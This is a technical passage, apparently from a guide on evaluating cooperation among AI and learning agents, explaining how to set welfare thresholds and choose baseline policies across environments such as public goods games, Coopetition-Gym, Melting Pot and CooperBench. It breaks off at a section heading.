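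The evaluator can base the choice of f on each agent's need for 7 units per round, or 84 over twelve rounds. An agent gets 20 units if the group takes everything at once and 120 if all five fish at the sustainable limit, so a need of 84 corresponds to f = 0.64. The evaluator should still check every round separately, because a large catch in the last round does not help an agent that starved in the third.

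Rehm's experiments also show how much a group's measured success depends on the definition of survival. In another version, the lake gradually shrinks until it yields only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. A run succeeded if the group lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, but removing a member by vote did not count as starvation. When the models could reason at length before deciding, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, all by removing members. When the group instead started with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs again succeeded, but ten of them kept all five members. An evaluator who wants everyone to survive has to include that in the criterion and check that the available resources make it possible.

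"Survival" can refer to different measures. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, which is a survival rate of 53%. *Theory of Scene* (2026) instead reports how long the resource lasts as a percentage of the twelve monthly rounds. GPT-4o's resource lasted 9.3 months on average, or 78% by this measure. The same runs would therefore fail a threshold of "75% survival" under the first measure and pass it under the second.

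A survival requirement needs a minimum welfare threshold as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained five simple learning agents to maximise the group's average catch, with half of their training moves chosen at random. In the test, the lake survived all twelve months and no agent overfished. But each agent caught only 2 tons all year, one tenth of what it would have got by helping to empty the lake in the first month.

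If a resource has no obvious collapse point, the evaluator may be able to derive a floor from how it renews. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the floor for their energy reserve at half full, because draining it further slows its refill. They tested groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 for 24 rounds. When demand was at or below the maximum refill rate, the average reserve stayed at or above the floor. When demand was a fifth higher, the average reserve fell below the floor between rounds 5 and 7 for all three models.

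The researchers also calculated what a planner could achieve by giving all four users the same fixed rule for contributing energy, drawing it and cutting their demand. The planner kept the reserve at or above the floor in every condition. The search was too narrow to find the best possible policy, but one policy that keeps the reserve at or above the floor is enough to prove that the models could have avoided the shortage.

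### Estimating the best joint welfare

Finding W* is harder, because the evaluator has to show that no combination of policies does better. A simple argument is sometimes enough. In the fishery, the lake starts with 100 tons and can gain at most 50 between one month and the next. There are eleven intervals in a year, so the group can't catch more than 100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons, or 130 per agent. It reaches this maximum if each agent catches 10 tons a month for eleven months and the group empties the lake in the twelfth.

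Bharadwaj and colleagues found a different optimum, 120 tons per agent, because they assumed a fishery with no final month. *Cooperate or Collapse* also treats 120 as full efficiency. That figure is the better reference if the test represents a fishery that people will go on using, since the plan that yields 130 leaves no fish. With W_N = 20 and f = 0.6, the pass threshold is 80 tons when W* is 120, and 86 when it is 130. GPT-4o's groups averaged 66 tons per agent in 2024, so they would fail either way. That catch is 55% of the sustainable optimum but 46% of the possible gains from cooperation, because even a group that catches all the fish immediately gets 20 tons per agent.

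In a larger environment, the evaluator usually has to search for good policies and use the best welfare found as an estimate of W*. Apart from chance variation, this estimate can't be higher than the true W*, because some group of policies has achieved it. But it can easily be too low, which makes the threshold too lenient.

One shortcut is to consider only plans in which all agents take the same action at the same time. This turns the problem into one for a single decision-maker, which Bharadwaj and colleagues could solve exactly for the fishery. But it excludes plans in which agents take turns or do different jobs. If defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earned 7 points instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points per move, more than the 3 they would still earn by always cooperating. In Clean Up, some agents have to clean the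 river while others harvest.

Another approach is to train all the agents on the group's total or average reward and treat the result as W*. This can fail badly. In the fishery, the agents trained this way caught only 2 tons each, which would put the estimate of W* below W_N. When the researchers reduced the share of random moves in training from a half to a tenth, the catch per agent rose to 113 tons, close to the optimum of 120. With 200 agents and a proportionally larger lake, the same two settings produced 48 and 20 tons, although the optimum was still 120. An evaluator who accepted 48 tons as the optimum would set the bar at about 37 tons instead of 80. Evaluators can reduce this risk by trying several training methods and settings, and treating large differences between the results as a sign that the search has not found the optimum.

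### Reference policies in Coopetition-Gym

Some test suites supply reference policies from game theory so that evaluators don't have to find their own. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, May 2026) describes a suite of twenty environments in which agents both cooperate and compete, as business partners do when they create value together and then divide it. At every step, each agent chooses how much of its endowment to put into cooperation. The environments form four groups of five, based on mutual dependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity. Most have two to six agents and last 40 to 200 steps. Four represent real cases, such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens.

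The suite includes seven game-theoretic reference policies, which calculate their actions from the rules of the environment instead of learning them. In the collective-action environments, one gives the selfish equilibrium as a lower reference and others give a social optimum as an upper reference. The reciprocity environments also have a lower and an upper reference. These pairs are natural candidates for W_N and W*. The environments based on mutual dependence and trust each have only an equilibrium reference, so evaluators have to find W* another way. They can start by finding which constant level of cooperation gives the best result. To do this, they can run the suite's 101 constant-action policies, each contributing a fixed share of the endowment at every step, from 0% to 100% in 1% increments.

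The upper reference for collective action is the highest return that agents can get by repeating the same action throughout an episode. Pant and Yu compared it with ISAC, a learning method that trains each agent separately. In this comparison, each agent's reward included a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. ISAC beat the reference in all five environments, so the reference is not a true ceiling.

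| Environment | ISAC's return | Best constant action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApacheProject | 5,539,736 | 5,484,826 | +1.00% |
| CoalitionFormation | 424,560 | 421,152 | +0.81% |
| LoyaltyTeam | 124,120 | 123,359 | +0.62% |
| PublicGoods | 183,372 | 182,166 | +0.66% |
| TeamProduction | 90,548 | 89,390 | +1.29% |

The differences are small, but ISAC earned a higher return in every training run. A likely reason is that payoffs in these environments depend partly on loyalty, which an agent builds up by contributing over several steps. A learned policy can adjust its contribution as loyalty builds up, whereas a constant action cannot. Pant and Yu attribute the result to such changes in action over time. They rule out exploitation because none of their 504 tests of sudden defection let an agent gain at its partners' expense. But those tests used scripted actions, so they don't directly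 show how ISAC earned its extra return.

An error of this size matters most where the gains from cooperation are small. If an evaluator underestimated W* by as much as in TeamProduction, the estimate would be about 15.8 tokens instead of 16 in setting A, and 11.85 instead of 12 in setting C. The bars at f = 0.6 would each fall by only about 0.1 tokens, but the underestimate is 3% of the gains from cooperation in A and nearly 8% in C. ISAC's return may not be the maximum either, since a better learner could beat it.

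Chance can push the estimate the other way. If an evaluator runs 101 policies a few times each and takes the highest average, that average will probably be too high, because luck probably helped the policy come first. Rerunning that policy with new random seeds, and using only the new results, removes this bias. The evaluator should then publish the figure as the best known welfare, along with the policy that achieved it. If somebody later finds a better policy, the evaluator can issue a new version of the bar and rescore earlier agents against it, so that old and new verdicts are comparable.

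## Why a bound set in one environment fails in another

An evaluator who has justified a bar of 14 tokens per player in setting A may want to reuse it in settings B and C. The three settings differ only in the multiplier r, but this changes how much players must contribute to reach the bar. Welfare per player is 10 + 10(r − 1)x, where x is the average share of tokens contributed, so the players reach 14 when x = 4/(10(r − 1)).

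| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens needed to reach 14 | 67% | 20% | 200% (impossible) |
| Four free riders | 10, fail | 10, fail | 10, fail |
| One full contributor, three free riders | 11.5, fail | 15, pass | 10.5, fail |
| Four random players | 13, fail | 20, pass | 11, fail |
| Four full contributors | 16, pass | 30, pass | 12, fail |

In B, players who choose at random pass easily, and so does a group in which only one in four players contributes. In C, even perfect cooperation fails. The evaluator will soon notice the mistake in C because no agent passes. The mistake in B is more dangerous because the evaluator has no reason to investigate a test that agents keep passing.

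These settings differ only in how much agents gain from cooperating. Real environments usually differ in several other ways, any one of which can make a fixed threshold fail.

### Units, offsets and whose payoffs count

A player's incentives stay the same if every payoff R becomes aR + b, where a is positive. Multiplying by a changes the unit, and adding b gives everyone a fixed extra sum. A fixed bar doesn't adjust to either change. If payoffs in setting A are recorded in tenths of a token, free riders earn 100 instead of 10 and pass a bar of 14. If payoffs stay in whole tokens but each player gets 5 extra per round, free riders earn 15 and also pass. Requiring the same cooperation as before would take a bar of 140 in the first case and 19 in the second.

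The factor a must be the same for all players. If only one player's payoffs are counted in tenths of a unit, everyone's incentives stay the same, but that player's payoff dominates the group average. The extra sum b must also be independent of what the players do. In TrustDilemma, a two-player environment in Coopetition-Gym, an episode ends early if trust collapses completely. A bonus for every step would therefore change the game by giving the players another reason to maintain trust.

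Differences in reward scale also cause trouble in training. Agapiou and colleagues added a component to their learning algorithms that adjusts for these differences, because otherwise the same training settings would not have suited all of Melting Pot's substrates.

The evaluator also has to know whose payoffs an agent's reward includes. Suppose that in setting A each player's reward is its own payoff plus a fifth of the other three players' payoffs. Four free riders then each receive a reward of 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 and pass the bar of 14, although contributing a token still lowers the contributor's reward by 0.36. Pant and Yu trained algorithms with and without a term of this kind. Without it, the median return was about 60% lower in the collective-action environments and 24% lower in the trust environments. Part of the difference may reflect a change in behaviour, since the agents were learning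 from different rewards, but a bar based on one version would still be wrong for the other.

### Episode length

If the evaluator adds up rewards over a whole episode, a longer episode makes a fixed bar easier to reach. In setting A, a bar of 14 tokens per round comes to 140 over ten rounds. If the episode runs for fifteen rounds, players who never contribute earn 150 and pass.

CartPole, a single-agent task from the software library Gym, is a simple example. The agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for every step until the pole falls or the episode reaches its limit. EnvPool's *Classic Control* lists a limit of 200 steps and a reward threshold of 195 for the first version, and a limit of 500 steps and a threshold of 475 for the second. With a threshold of 195, an agent could pass the longer version by balancing the pole for 39% of the episode, while a threshold of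 475 would be impossible to reach in the shorter version.

The two thresholds are also different proportions of the maximum score, since 195 is 97.5% of 200 and 475 is 95% of 500. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* lists the second threshold as 475, but its description of the rewards gives 500, which an agent can average only if it never drops the pole.

Cooperation benchmarks can have the same problem. Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* defines an episode's return as the sum of rewards over all agents and all steps. Pant and Yu ran the environment based on Samsung and Sony's joint venture for 40 steps, but the code's default is 100. If someone set a threshold from their results and ran the default, the agents would have two and a half times as many steps to reach it.

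Averaging per round removes this problem only if behaviour stays the same from round to round. Suppose a free rider plays with three matchers, who cut their contributions by a third every round. In setting A, average welfare per player per round is 14.5 tokens in a one-round test, 13.75 over two rounds, 11.3 over ten and 10.1 over a hundred. The free rider passes a bar of 14 in the one-round test and fails it in the longer ones, although its policy never changes.

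### The number of players

Total welfare depends on the number of players, so a threshold set for one group size may not suit another. Four players who average 14 tokens earn 56 in total, while six free riders who average only 10 earn 60. Using average welfare per player solves this problem, but adding players to a public goods game also changes the game itself, in ways that depend on what the designer keeps constant.

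Suppose the group in setting A grows from four to ten. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, full cooperation still gives each player 16 tokens, and reaching the bar of 14 still requires the group to contribute 67% of its tokens. But a contributor gets back 0.16 of each token instead of 0.40, so free riding is more tempting. If the designer instead keeps the contributor's return at 0.40, the multiplier rises to 4 and full cooperation gives each player 40 tokens. The group can then reach the bar by contributing only 13% of its tokens.

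### The spread of real returns

Pant and Yu report very different returns across Coopetition-Gym environments, even within a group of five built on the same theory of collective action. ISAC earned about 5.54 million in ApacheProject and about 90,500 in TeamProduction, a 61-fold difference, although it scored just above the best constant action in both. With a pass threshold of 100,000, ISAC and every constant-action policy would fail in TeamProduction, but that threshold is less than 2% of ISAC's return in ApacheProject.

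Most of the gap must come from the payoff rules, because episode length and the number of agents differ too little to explain it. TeamProduction has four agents and 100 steps. Pant and Yu give ApacheProject five agents in one place and six in another, and they use 60 steps in their study, although the default is 100. Even with six agents and 100 steps, ISAC's return per agent per step would be about 40 times as high in ApacheProject as in TeamProduction.

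Under the same threshold, random play can pass in one group of the suite's environments while a trained method fails in another. If the evaluator required an average return of 40,000, random play would pass in the collective-action group, where it averages 56,780, and in the reciprocity group, where it averages 42,680. A trained method called MASAC would fail in the mutual-dependence group with 39,733, although random play averages only 17,595 there.

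### The skill and goodwill of co-players

Changing the co-players can make an environment much harder or easier, even if the rules, length and number of players stay the same. In setting A, a focal agent with three random co-players can raise welfare to at most 13.75 tokens on average, so no agent can reliably reach 14. With three unconditional contributors as co-players, even a free rider passes.

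In Allelopathic Harvest, Melting Pot's berry-planting game from the 2023 contest, a player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Two of the game's scenarios place four focal players who prefer red with twelve co-players, who tend to plant green in the first scenario and red in the second. A focal player that eats 100 berries of the co-players' colour earns 100 points in the first and 200 in the second. With a pass mark of 150, the same behaviour would fail in the first scenario and pass in the second.

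Co-players who agree on a colour also increase the supply of food, because a berry's chance of ripening rises with the number of plants of its colour. A field planted entirely in one colour ripens three times as fast as one divided equally among three colours. A high return may therefore result more from the co-players' planting than from the focal agents' cooperation.

When co-players are skilled, the best policy can be to do nothing useful. In one Melting Pot kitchen scenario, the random agent scored higher than every trained agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the way of competent co-players, while the trained agents interfered with them. In one Clean Up scenario, an agent trained directly on that scenario to maximise its own return (an "exploiter") did no better than random play. A bound that works in other Clean Up scenarios may be unreachable in that one.

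### Chance in the environment

Chance can make a bar unreliable even when the average outcome stays the same. Suppose that in a variant of setting A the multiplier is either 0.6 or 2.6 in each round, with equal probability. It still averages 1.6, so players who contribute 70% of their tokens earn 14.2 on average and should pass a bar of 14. But welfare in a single round is either 7.2 or 21.2, and the group's average over ten rounds reaches 14 only 62% of the time. A group that contributes 50% should fail, since its expected average is 13, but it passes 38% of the time.

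Running 100 episodes of ten rounds makes the verdicts more reliable, with the better group passing about 82% of the time and the worse one almost never. The better group still fails fairly often because its true average is close to the threshold. In the original setting A, where the multiplier is fixed, one round would be enough to separate two groups with constant contributions.

An evaluator who moves a pass threshold to a less predictable environment also has to reconsider the number of episodes. Coopetition-Gym's protocol uses 100 episodes for most environments but only 50 for its larger "ecosystem" environments. The stated reason is higher variance, but higher variance calls for more episodes, and halving the number makes the uncertainty in the average about 40% larger.

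### Fixed rewards in software libraries

Gym's designers did not expect a threshold chosen for one environment to suit another. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes thresholds as ad hoc choices for each environment and gives the example of 90% of the score a very heavily trained agent can achieve. Even within one environment, such a threshold depends on how much the developers train the agent. In ApacheProject, two methods that Pant and Yu trained on each agent's own payoff had an average score of about 210,000 after 600,000 training steps and about 643,000 after a million. A 90% threshold would be about 189,000 in the first case and 579,000 in the second.

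Libraries still test multi-agent examples against fixed rewards. In a November 2025 copy of Ray's *test_utils.py*, a script run as a test fails unless it reaches a set reward within a set amount of training. If the user asks for several agents, the program copies the environment for each one and adds up their rewards. The user can change the default reward threshold, but it doesn't change automatically with the number of agents.

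One example from Ray requires a total reward of 600 from two CartPole agents, an average of 300 each. With the same threshold, four agents would need to average only 150, and a single agent could never pass, because the longer version of CartPole gives at most 500 points. An older Ray example used a threshold of 150 for four agents. If it also added up their rewards, the agents needed to average only 37.5 each.

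As of December 2026, Ray's *Examples* still lists multi-agent CartPole and calls it a foundational test. A fixed threshold does little harm in this test because each agent balances its own pole and the developers control the episode length and the number of agents. The test can show that the learning code works, but it doesn't measure cooperation.

MathWorks' MATLAB lets users stop training an agent once its average reward reaches a fixed value, such as 500, while the other agents continue. If the agents interact, the others may then learn behaviour that pushes the first agent's reward back below 500. Farama Foundation's multi-agent tutorial *RLlib* has no reward threshold. Its training stops after 5 million time steps, or 50,000 in automated tests, so those tests check only that the program runs.

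### A bar stated as a share of the gains

The usual fix is to require a share f of the gains from cooperation instead of a fixed amount of welfare. The threshold of 14 tokens in setting A corresponds to f = 2/3, which gives thresholds of 23.3 tokens in B and 11.3 in C. Random players fail in all three settings. The pass or fail results also stay the same if the unit or offset of the welfare measure changes.

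This removes differences in scale but not in difficulty. The next table shows how much one focal agent must contribute to meet a 60% bar with different co-players. The figures apply in all three settings because they concern the share of tokens contributed. They are averages over ten rounds and assume that the focal agent contributes the same amount every round.

| Three co-players | Group's share if the focal agent gives nothing | Group's share if it gives everything | Tokens it must give per round to reach 60% |
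|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute everything | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| Matchers | 22% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Random players | 37.5% | 62.5% | 9 |
| Never contribute | 0% | 25% | Impossible |

The bar is trivial to meet with generous co-players and impossible to meet with hostile ones. The evaluator can improve on this by recalculating both ends of the scale for each set of co-players, with the low end set to the welfare when the focal agent gives nothing and the high end to the welfare when it gives everything. A bar at 60% of that range requires the focal agent to give 6 tokens per round in every row.

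But giving 6 tokens is much easier to justify with some co-players than with others. With matchers, an agent that contributes everything earns more than a free rider. The other three kinds of co-player don't respond to the focal agent, so in setting A it loses 3.6 tokens per round by giving 6. If the co-players never contribute, the agent can again pass only by letting them exploit it.

The recalculated range can also be too narrow to use. If the best policy the evaluator can find is only slightly better than a poor one, 60% of the difference between them may be smaller than the variation due to chance.

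### Checking a bar before reusing it

Before reusing a threshold, the evaluator can run three policies in the new environment: random play, constant defection and a known competent policy. Each should play in the same seats, with the same co-players and for the same number of rounds as the agents under test, over enough episodes that the result isn't due to chance.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
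| Constant defection passes | The bar is too low, or the co-players reach it without help |
| Constant defection fails but random play passes | The bar requires no deliberate cooperation, as in setting B |
| The competent policy fails | The bar may be unreachable, as in setting C, or the policy may not be competent here |
| All three policies score about the same | The focal agents may have little influence on welfare, so the scenario probably can't tell good agents from bad ones |
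| Only the competent policy passes | The bar is usable, but may be stricter or more lenient than it was before |

If a competent policy fails, the evaluator should try another before concluding that the threshold is wrong. In a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors, Agapiou and colleagues found that one type of exploiter did no better than random play in any of five scenarios. They trained a different type to replace it, which achieved strong results.

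Standard baselines don't necessarily cover all three roles. Coopetition-Gym's protocol requires comparisons with random play, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and the learning method IPPO. It doesn't require constant defection, and the lowest level of constant cooperation it suggests is 35% of the endowment. IPPO is also a questionable choice for the competent policy, because in Pant and Yu's results it scored lower on average than random play in the mutual-dependence, collective-action and reciprocity groups. ISAC did far better than random play in all three groups.

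A bar can give the last result in the table and still require a different level of cooperation than before. In the public goods game, a bar of 14 gives that result for any multiplier from 1.4 to just below 1.8. At 1.4 the players have to contribute every token, while just below 1.8 they need only slightly more than half. An evaluator who wants to require the same level of cooperation as in setting A should therefore recalculate the bar from the new W_N and W*, even when 14 passes the check.

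## Choosing the baseline policies

A relative criterion adapts to a new environment because the baseline plays there too. How strict it is depends on the baseline, and an agent can beat several common baselines without cooperating.

The table shows four simple policies in one seat of setting A over ten rounds, with three kinds of co-player. The first figure is the policy's own payoff per round, and the second is welfare per player.

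| Policy in the focal seat | With three unconditional contributors | With three free riders | With three matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes nothing | 22 / 14.5 | 10 / 10 | 13.5 / 11.3 |
| Random | 19 / 15.3 | 7 / 10.8 | 14.8 / 13.7 |
| Contributes everything | 16 / 16 | 4 / 11.5 | 16 / 16 |
| Matcher | 16 / 16 | 9.4 / 10.2 | 16 / 16 |

The free rider ranks first on its own payoff with two of the three kinds of co-player, but last on welfare with all three.

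### Random play and constant actions

An agent that beats random play has probably learnt something, and the software is probably passing on its actions correctly, but the comparison shows little else. In the public goods game, a random player contributes 5 tokens on average, so its expected results match those of an agent that always contributes 5. A random player's results also depend on which actions are available. If the program offered only 0, 1 or 10 tokens, a random player would contribute 3.7 on average and be easier to beat.

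Evaluators can make random play a stronger baseline by choosing the probabilities that give the best average result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between services that can complete at most eight of their requests. If all nine choose independently with the same probability, the best probability gives 7.40 completions on average. A group that reliably does better must have divided up the services somehow. Evaluators can't detect this from how often agents choose each service. Two of the models chose each service at about the same rate whether the agents in a group received the same random number or different ones, but the groups with different numbers did markedly better.

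Constant defection shows how much welfare the co-players produce without the agent's help, and the agent deserves credit only for what it adds to that. Constant cooperation gives the highest possible welfare in this game, so a criterion can require an agent to come close to that level but not to exceed it.

A sweep of constant actions finds the best policy that never changes its behaviour. In the public goods game, it is enough to test contributing nothing and contributing everything, because an agent's payoff changes linearly with its contribution. In other games, the sweep should also include the levels in between. For example, in the game that Huynh and colleagues used, six players who each contribute 2 units a round avert the catastrophe and keep 20 units each, but they keep nothing if they each contribute 4.

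Coopetition-Gym includes 101 constant policies, so an agent can be compared with the best of them. Pant and Yu report that the learning method ISAC settled at 35% to 45% of the endowment in the collective-action environments, so full cooperation is probably not the best constant policy there. An agent could beat a constant full cooperator and still do worse than another constant policy. ISAC, the best learner in these environments, beat the best constant policy by only about 1%, so a policy that never reacts to its partners can do nearly as well.

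### Tit-for-tat and other conditional cooperators

The matcher is the conditional cooperator in the running example. Its whole program is:

```
in the first round:
    contribute 10
in every later round:
    total = tokens the other three contributed last round
    contribute total / 3
```

With three generous co-players, it contributes everything and earns 16 tokens in every round. With three selfish ones, it earns 4 in the first round and then stops contributing, so it earns 10 in each later round and averages 9.4 over ten rounds.

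No policy that always contributes the same amount can do as well as the matcher in both cases. A constant cooperator earns only 4 tokens among free riders, and a constant defector leaves generous co-players with 12 tokens instead of 16. An agent that does as well as the matcher in both must therefore have adjusted to its co-players.

The matcher's result also shows that the guard requiring focal agents to earn at least 10 tokens is too strict. The matcher fails it among free riders because of its first-round loss. Any agent that opens by cooperating will lose something to free riders, so a ten-round test should set this guard at about 9.4.

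Pant and Yu ran tit-for-tat alongside 16 trained methods. The next table compares average returns in the four groups of environments.

| Group of environments | Tit-for-tat | Best method trained in all five environments | Tit-for-tat as a share of the best | Trained methods that tit-for-tat beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | 33,066 | 69,613 | 47% | 5 of 16 |
| Trust | 44,762 | 65,496 | 68% | 9 of 15 |
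| Collective action | 610,835 | 1,272,300 | 48% | 11 of 16 |
| Reciprocity | 110,098 | 126,145 | 87% | 12 of 16 |

In the reciprocity group, only four trained methods beat a one-line rule. Comparing trained methods only with each other would not have shown this. The collective-action figures are less informative because one environment, ApacheProject, accounts for 87% of the best method's total.

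If tit-for-tat fills every seat, each copy repeats the opening move for the whole episode, so the baseline is a constant action whose score depends on that move. To test whether an agent can respond to others, the evaluator has to pair both the agent and tit-for-tat with co-players whose behaviour varies.

### Policies that ignore their observations

Agents can pass some coordination tests without reacting to what they observe. The best-known example is a set of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presented these battles as requiring rich cooperative behaviour from agents that see only part of the battlefield.

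In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. In several battles, these blind policies won about as often as policies with normal observations. At least one of two training methods produced a good blind policy in 10 of the 14 battles. Each battle always began with the same types of units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of moves was often enough to win.

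Ellis and colleagues then built a new version, SMACv2, with random teams and starting positions. The blind policy did not learn to play well on any SMACv2 map. Researchers still use both versions, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Later work extended the question to memory. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that many common benchmarks don't require agents to reason about the past. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared policies with and without memory in 37 scenarios and found that memory reliably helped in 16. Those 16 included all 12 StarCraft-style scenarios, nine in the old style and three in the new.

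Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions. It did in two thirds of the old StarCraft-style scenarios and two thirds of the new ones, so they suspect that the redesign did not increase this dependence as intended. The result covers only three new scenarios, which is too few to be sure.

The public goods game has a similar weakness if the agent knows how many rounds remain. Suppose an agent in setting A plays with three matchers and contributes everything for eight rounds and nothing in the last two. It averages 16.8 tokens per round, more than the matcher's 16, without looking at what the others do. An evaluator can prevent this by varying the number of rounds and not announcing it.

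### Hand-coded specialists and trained algorithms

A hand-coded specialist relies on its author's knowledge of one environment. An agent that beats a good specialist has found more than a few obvious rules. Yadav and colleagues' scripted group played their information-sharing task perfectly, which showed how much output the language models had missed. But a specialist takes work to write for each environment, and it provides little information about environments its author did not consider.

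Trained algorithms are the natural baseline for the claim that a new training method is better than existing ones. One algorithm is rarely enough, because the strongest can differ between environments. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with six others in four layouts of a game where partners are often out of sight. Of those six, GOAT was the strongest in three layouts but the second weakest in the fourth.

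In that fourth layout, the new method scored 25.4, against 19.0 for GOAT and 24.0 for the best of the six. Comparing it with GOAT alone would have made the improvement look more than four times as large. The standard error of the new method's score was 8.9, so even the 6.4-point gap over GOAT could easily be due to chance.

### One agent doing the whole task

For teams of language models, a single agent that does all the work is a useful baseline. If the single agent succeeds at a task where the team fails, the model can do the task, and the team's failure comes from dividing the work.

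*CooperBench* (2026) applies this comparison to programming. Two agents each add one feature to the same codebase, while the single agent adds both. The documentation for CooperBench defines the coordination deficit as

deficit = (single agent's success rate − pair's success rate) / single agent's success rate

CooperBench reports success rates of roughly 50% for one agent and 25% for a pair, a relative deficit of 50%. A later report from the same project, using GPT-5.5, found a much smaller gap. A single agent passed 362 of 652 tasks (56%), and pairs that could exchange code through the version-control system Git passed 329 of 645 (51%). This relative deficit of about 8% could be due to chance.

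The success rate rose to 61% when one agent led the pair and combined the code, and both shared a task list and notes. The number of tasks differs slightly between conditions, but the conditions would rank the same if every missing run counted as a failure. In 72% of the ordinary pairs' failures, the combined code was too broken for any test to run, so the main difficulty was putting the two features together.

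A single agent can also serve as a baseline for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) separately asked one agent and a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs that no software could meet at the same time. The share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, but only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6.

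On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one task holds on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's behaviour as a target range because a higher safety score is not always better. Software that treats every patient catches every case, but it costs $4,000 per patient when the limit is $1,000. An agent with the ordinary instructions set one end of the range, and an agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety set the other. Several of their remedies for teams also added safety wording, so comparison with the second agent helped to show whether a remedy did more than add a safety reminder.

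*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. In one environment, researchers' agents share a limited budget for running jobs. A coordinator (one agent that serves everyone) achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5. A team with one agent per person achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not.

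A team can score higher than the coordinator, however. In a second environment, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic and rebook the patients they displace. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinator in 84.3%. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%. The coordinator did not have those instructions, so this result doesn't show that a team is better than one agent with the same guidance.

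### Weak, exploitative and faulty baselines

A weak baseline can make a relative criterion easy to pass. In setting A, an agent that always gives 6 tokens to three matchers raises welfare to 14.1, which beats random play's 13.7 but is well short of the matcher's 16. The evaluator can address this by choosing several baselines in advance and requiring the agent to do about as well as the best of them. Random play is still worth including because it can reveal a broken test.

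The best baseline is a poor standard for agents to match if it exploits a flaw in the measure, as the hand-coded winners of the 2023 Melting Pot contest did. For example, the agent that stops contributing two rounds before the end earns more than the matcher, but its co-players average 15.1 tokens instead of 16. If it set the standard for focal return, agents that cooperate to the end would fail. The evaluator should apply the guards to the baselines too. A script that scores well but fails a guard shouldn't set the pass mark, though it is useful evidence that the measure needs changing.

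Small details of a baseline's program can also change its score. If one of four matchers contributes nothing in one round by mistake, the matchers then copy one another's reduced contributions, and the group average stays at 7.5 tokens for the rest of the game. Welfare falls from 16 to 14.5. A more forgiving version, which contributes one token more than the average up to the limit of 10, returns to full contributions three rounds after the mistake. However, it earns an average of 8.9 tokens among free riders instead of 9.4.

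Published code leaves some details of a baseline policy undecided. The sample tit-for-tat program on the Coopetition-Gym website stores an opening contribution of 0.5 but never uses it, and it handles only two players. Anyone who adapts it to six players has to decide whether it should copy the average contribution, the lowest or something else. The sample results table on the same website is a template with made-up scores, so evaluators can't use it to check their own versions.

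Trained baselines can fail outright. Pant and Yu trained three related methods in ApacheProject. These methods broke down numerically in all 78 runs where rewards included partners' payoffs, but in only 4 of the 39 runs where each agent received only its own payoff. Beating a broken baseline is not evidence of cooperation. Evaluators can best guard against this by publishing the baseline's code and settings, checking that it reaches its known score in a simple case, and testing a few reasonable variants. If the verdict changes between variants, they should report that the result depends on the implementation.

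### What to hold fixed

The agent and the baseline should play with the same co-players, in the same seats. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that partners from an agent's own training method share an architecture, so the agent may already have implicit knowledge of them. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every method with the same 12 unfamiliar partners.

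Both should also use the same list of random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as starting positions, because otherwise one may get easier episodes. Coopetition-Gym's protocol reserves seeds 0 to 99 for evaluation and 100 to 104 for training, so that agents don't practise on the test episodes.

What a baseline can observe needs the same care. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a language model writes StarCraft scripts using information about the whole battlefield. If such a script were compared with agents that see only their surroundings, a difference in score could reflect skill, access to information, or both. The coordinator in the study by Paliskara and colleagues has the same advantage, because it receives every user's request. In the clinic, however, some agent had all the relevant facts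 by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose information arrived over several calls. Lack of information therefore explains only part of the gap.

Compute includes training time, tuning, and the work done during the test. Pant and Yu used the same settings for each method in every environment. An evaluator who tunes a new agent for each environment should tune the baselines in the same way.

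In the CooperBench report, the lead agent typically worked for about two minutes after its teammate had finished. Token counts were not recorded, so some of the team's advantage over the single agent may have come from doing more work. A fairer test would give the single agent the same total number of tokens as the team, including enough to check and revise its code.

The software around a model can matter as much as the amount of compute. On about 50 CooperBench tasks, two agent programs did almost equally well with a single agent, passing 54% and 56%. With pairs of agents, the first passed 50% and the second 42%. The sample is small, but the pairs' pass rate was 7% lower than the single agent's with one program and 26% lower with the other, so the evaluator should use the same program for the team and the single agent.

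## Turning the comparison into a score

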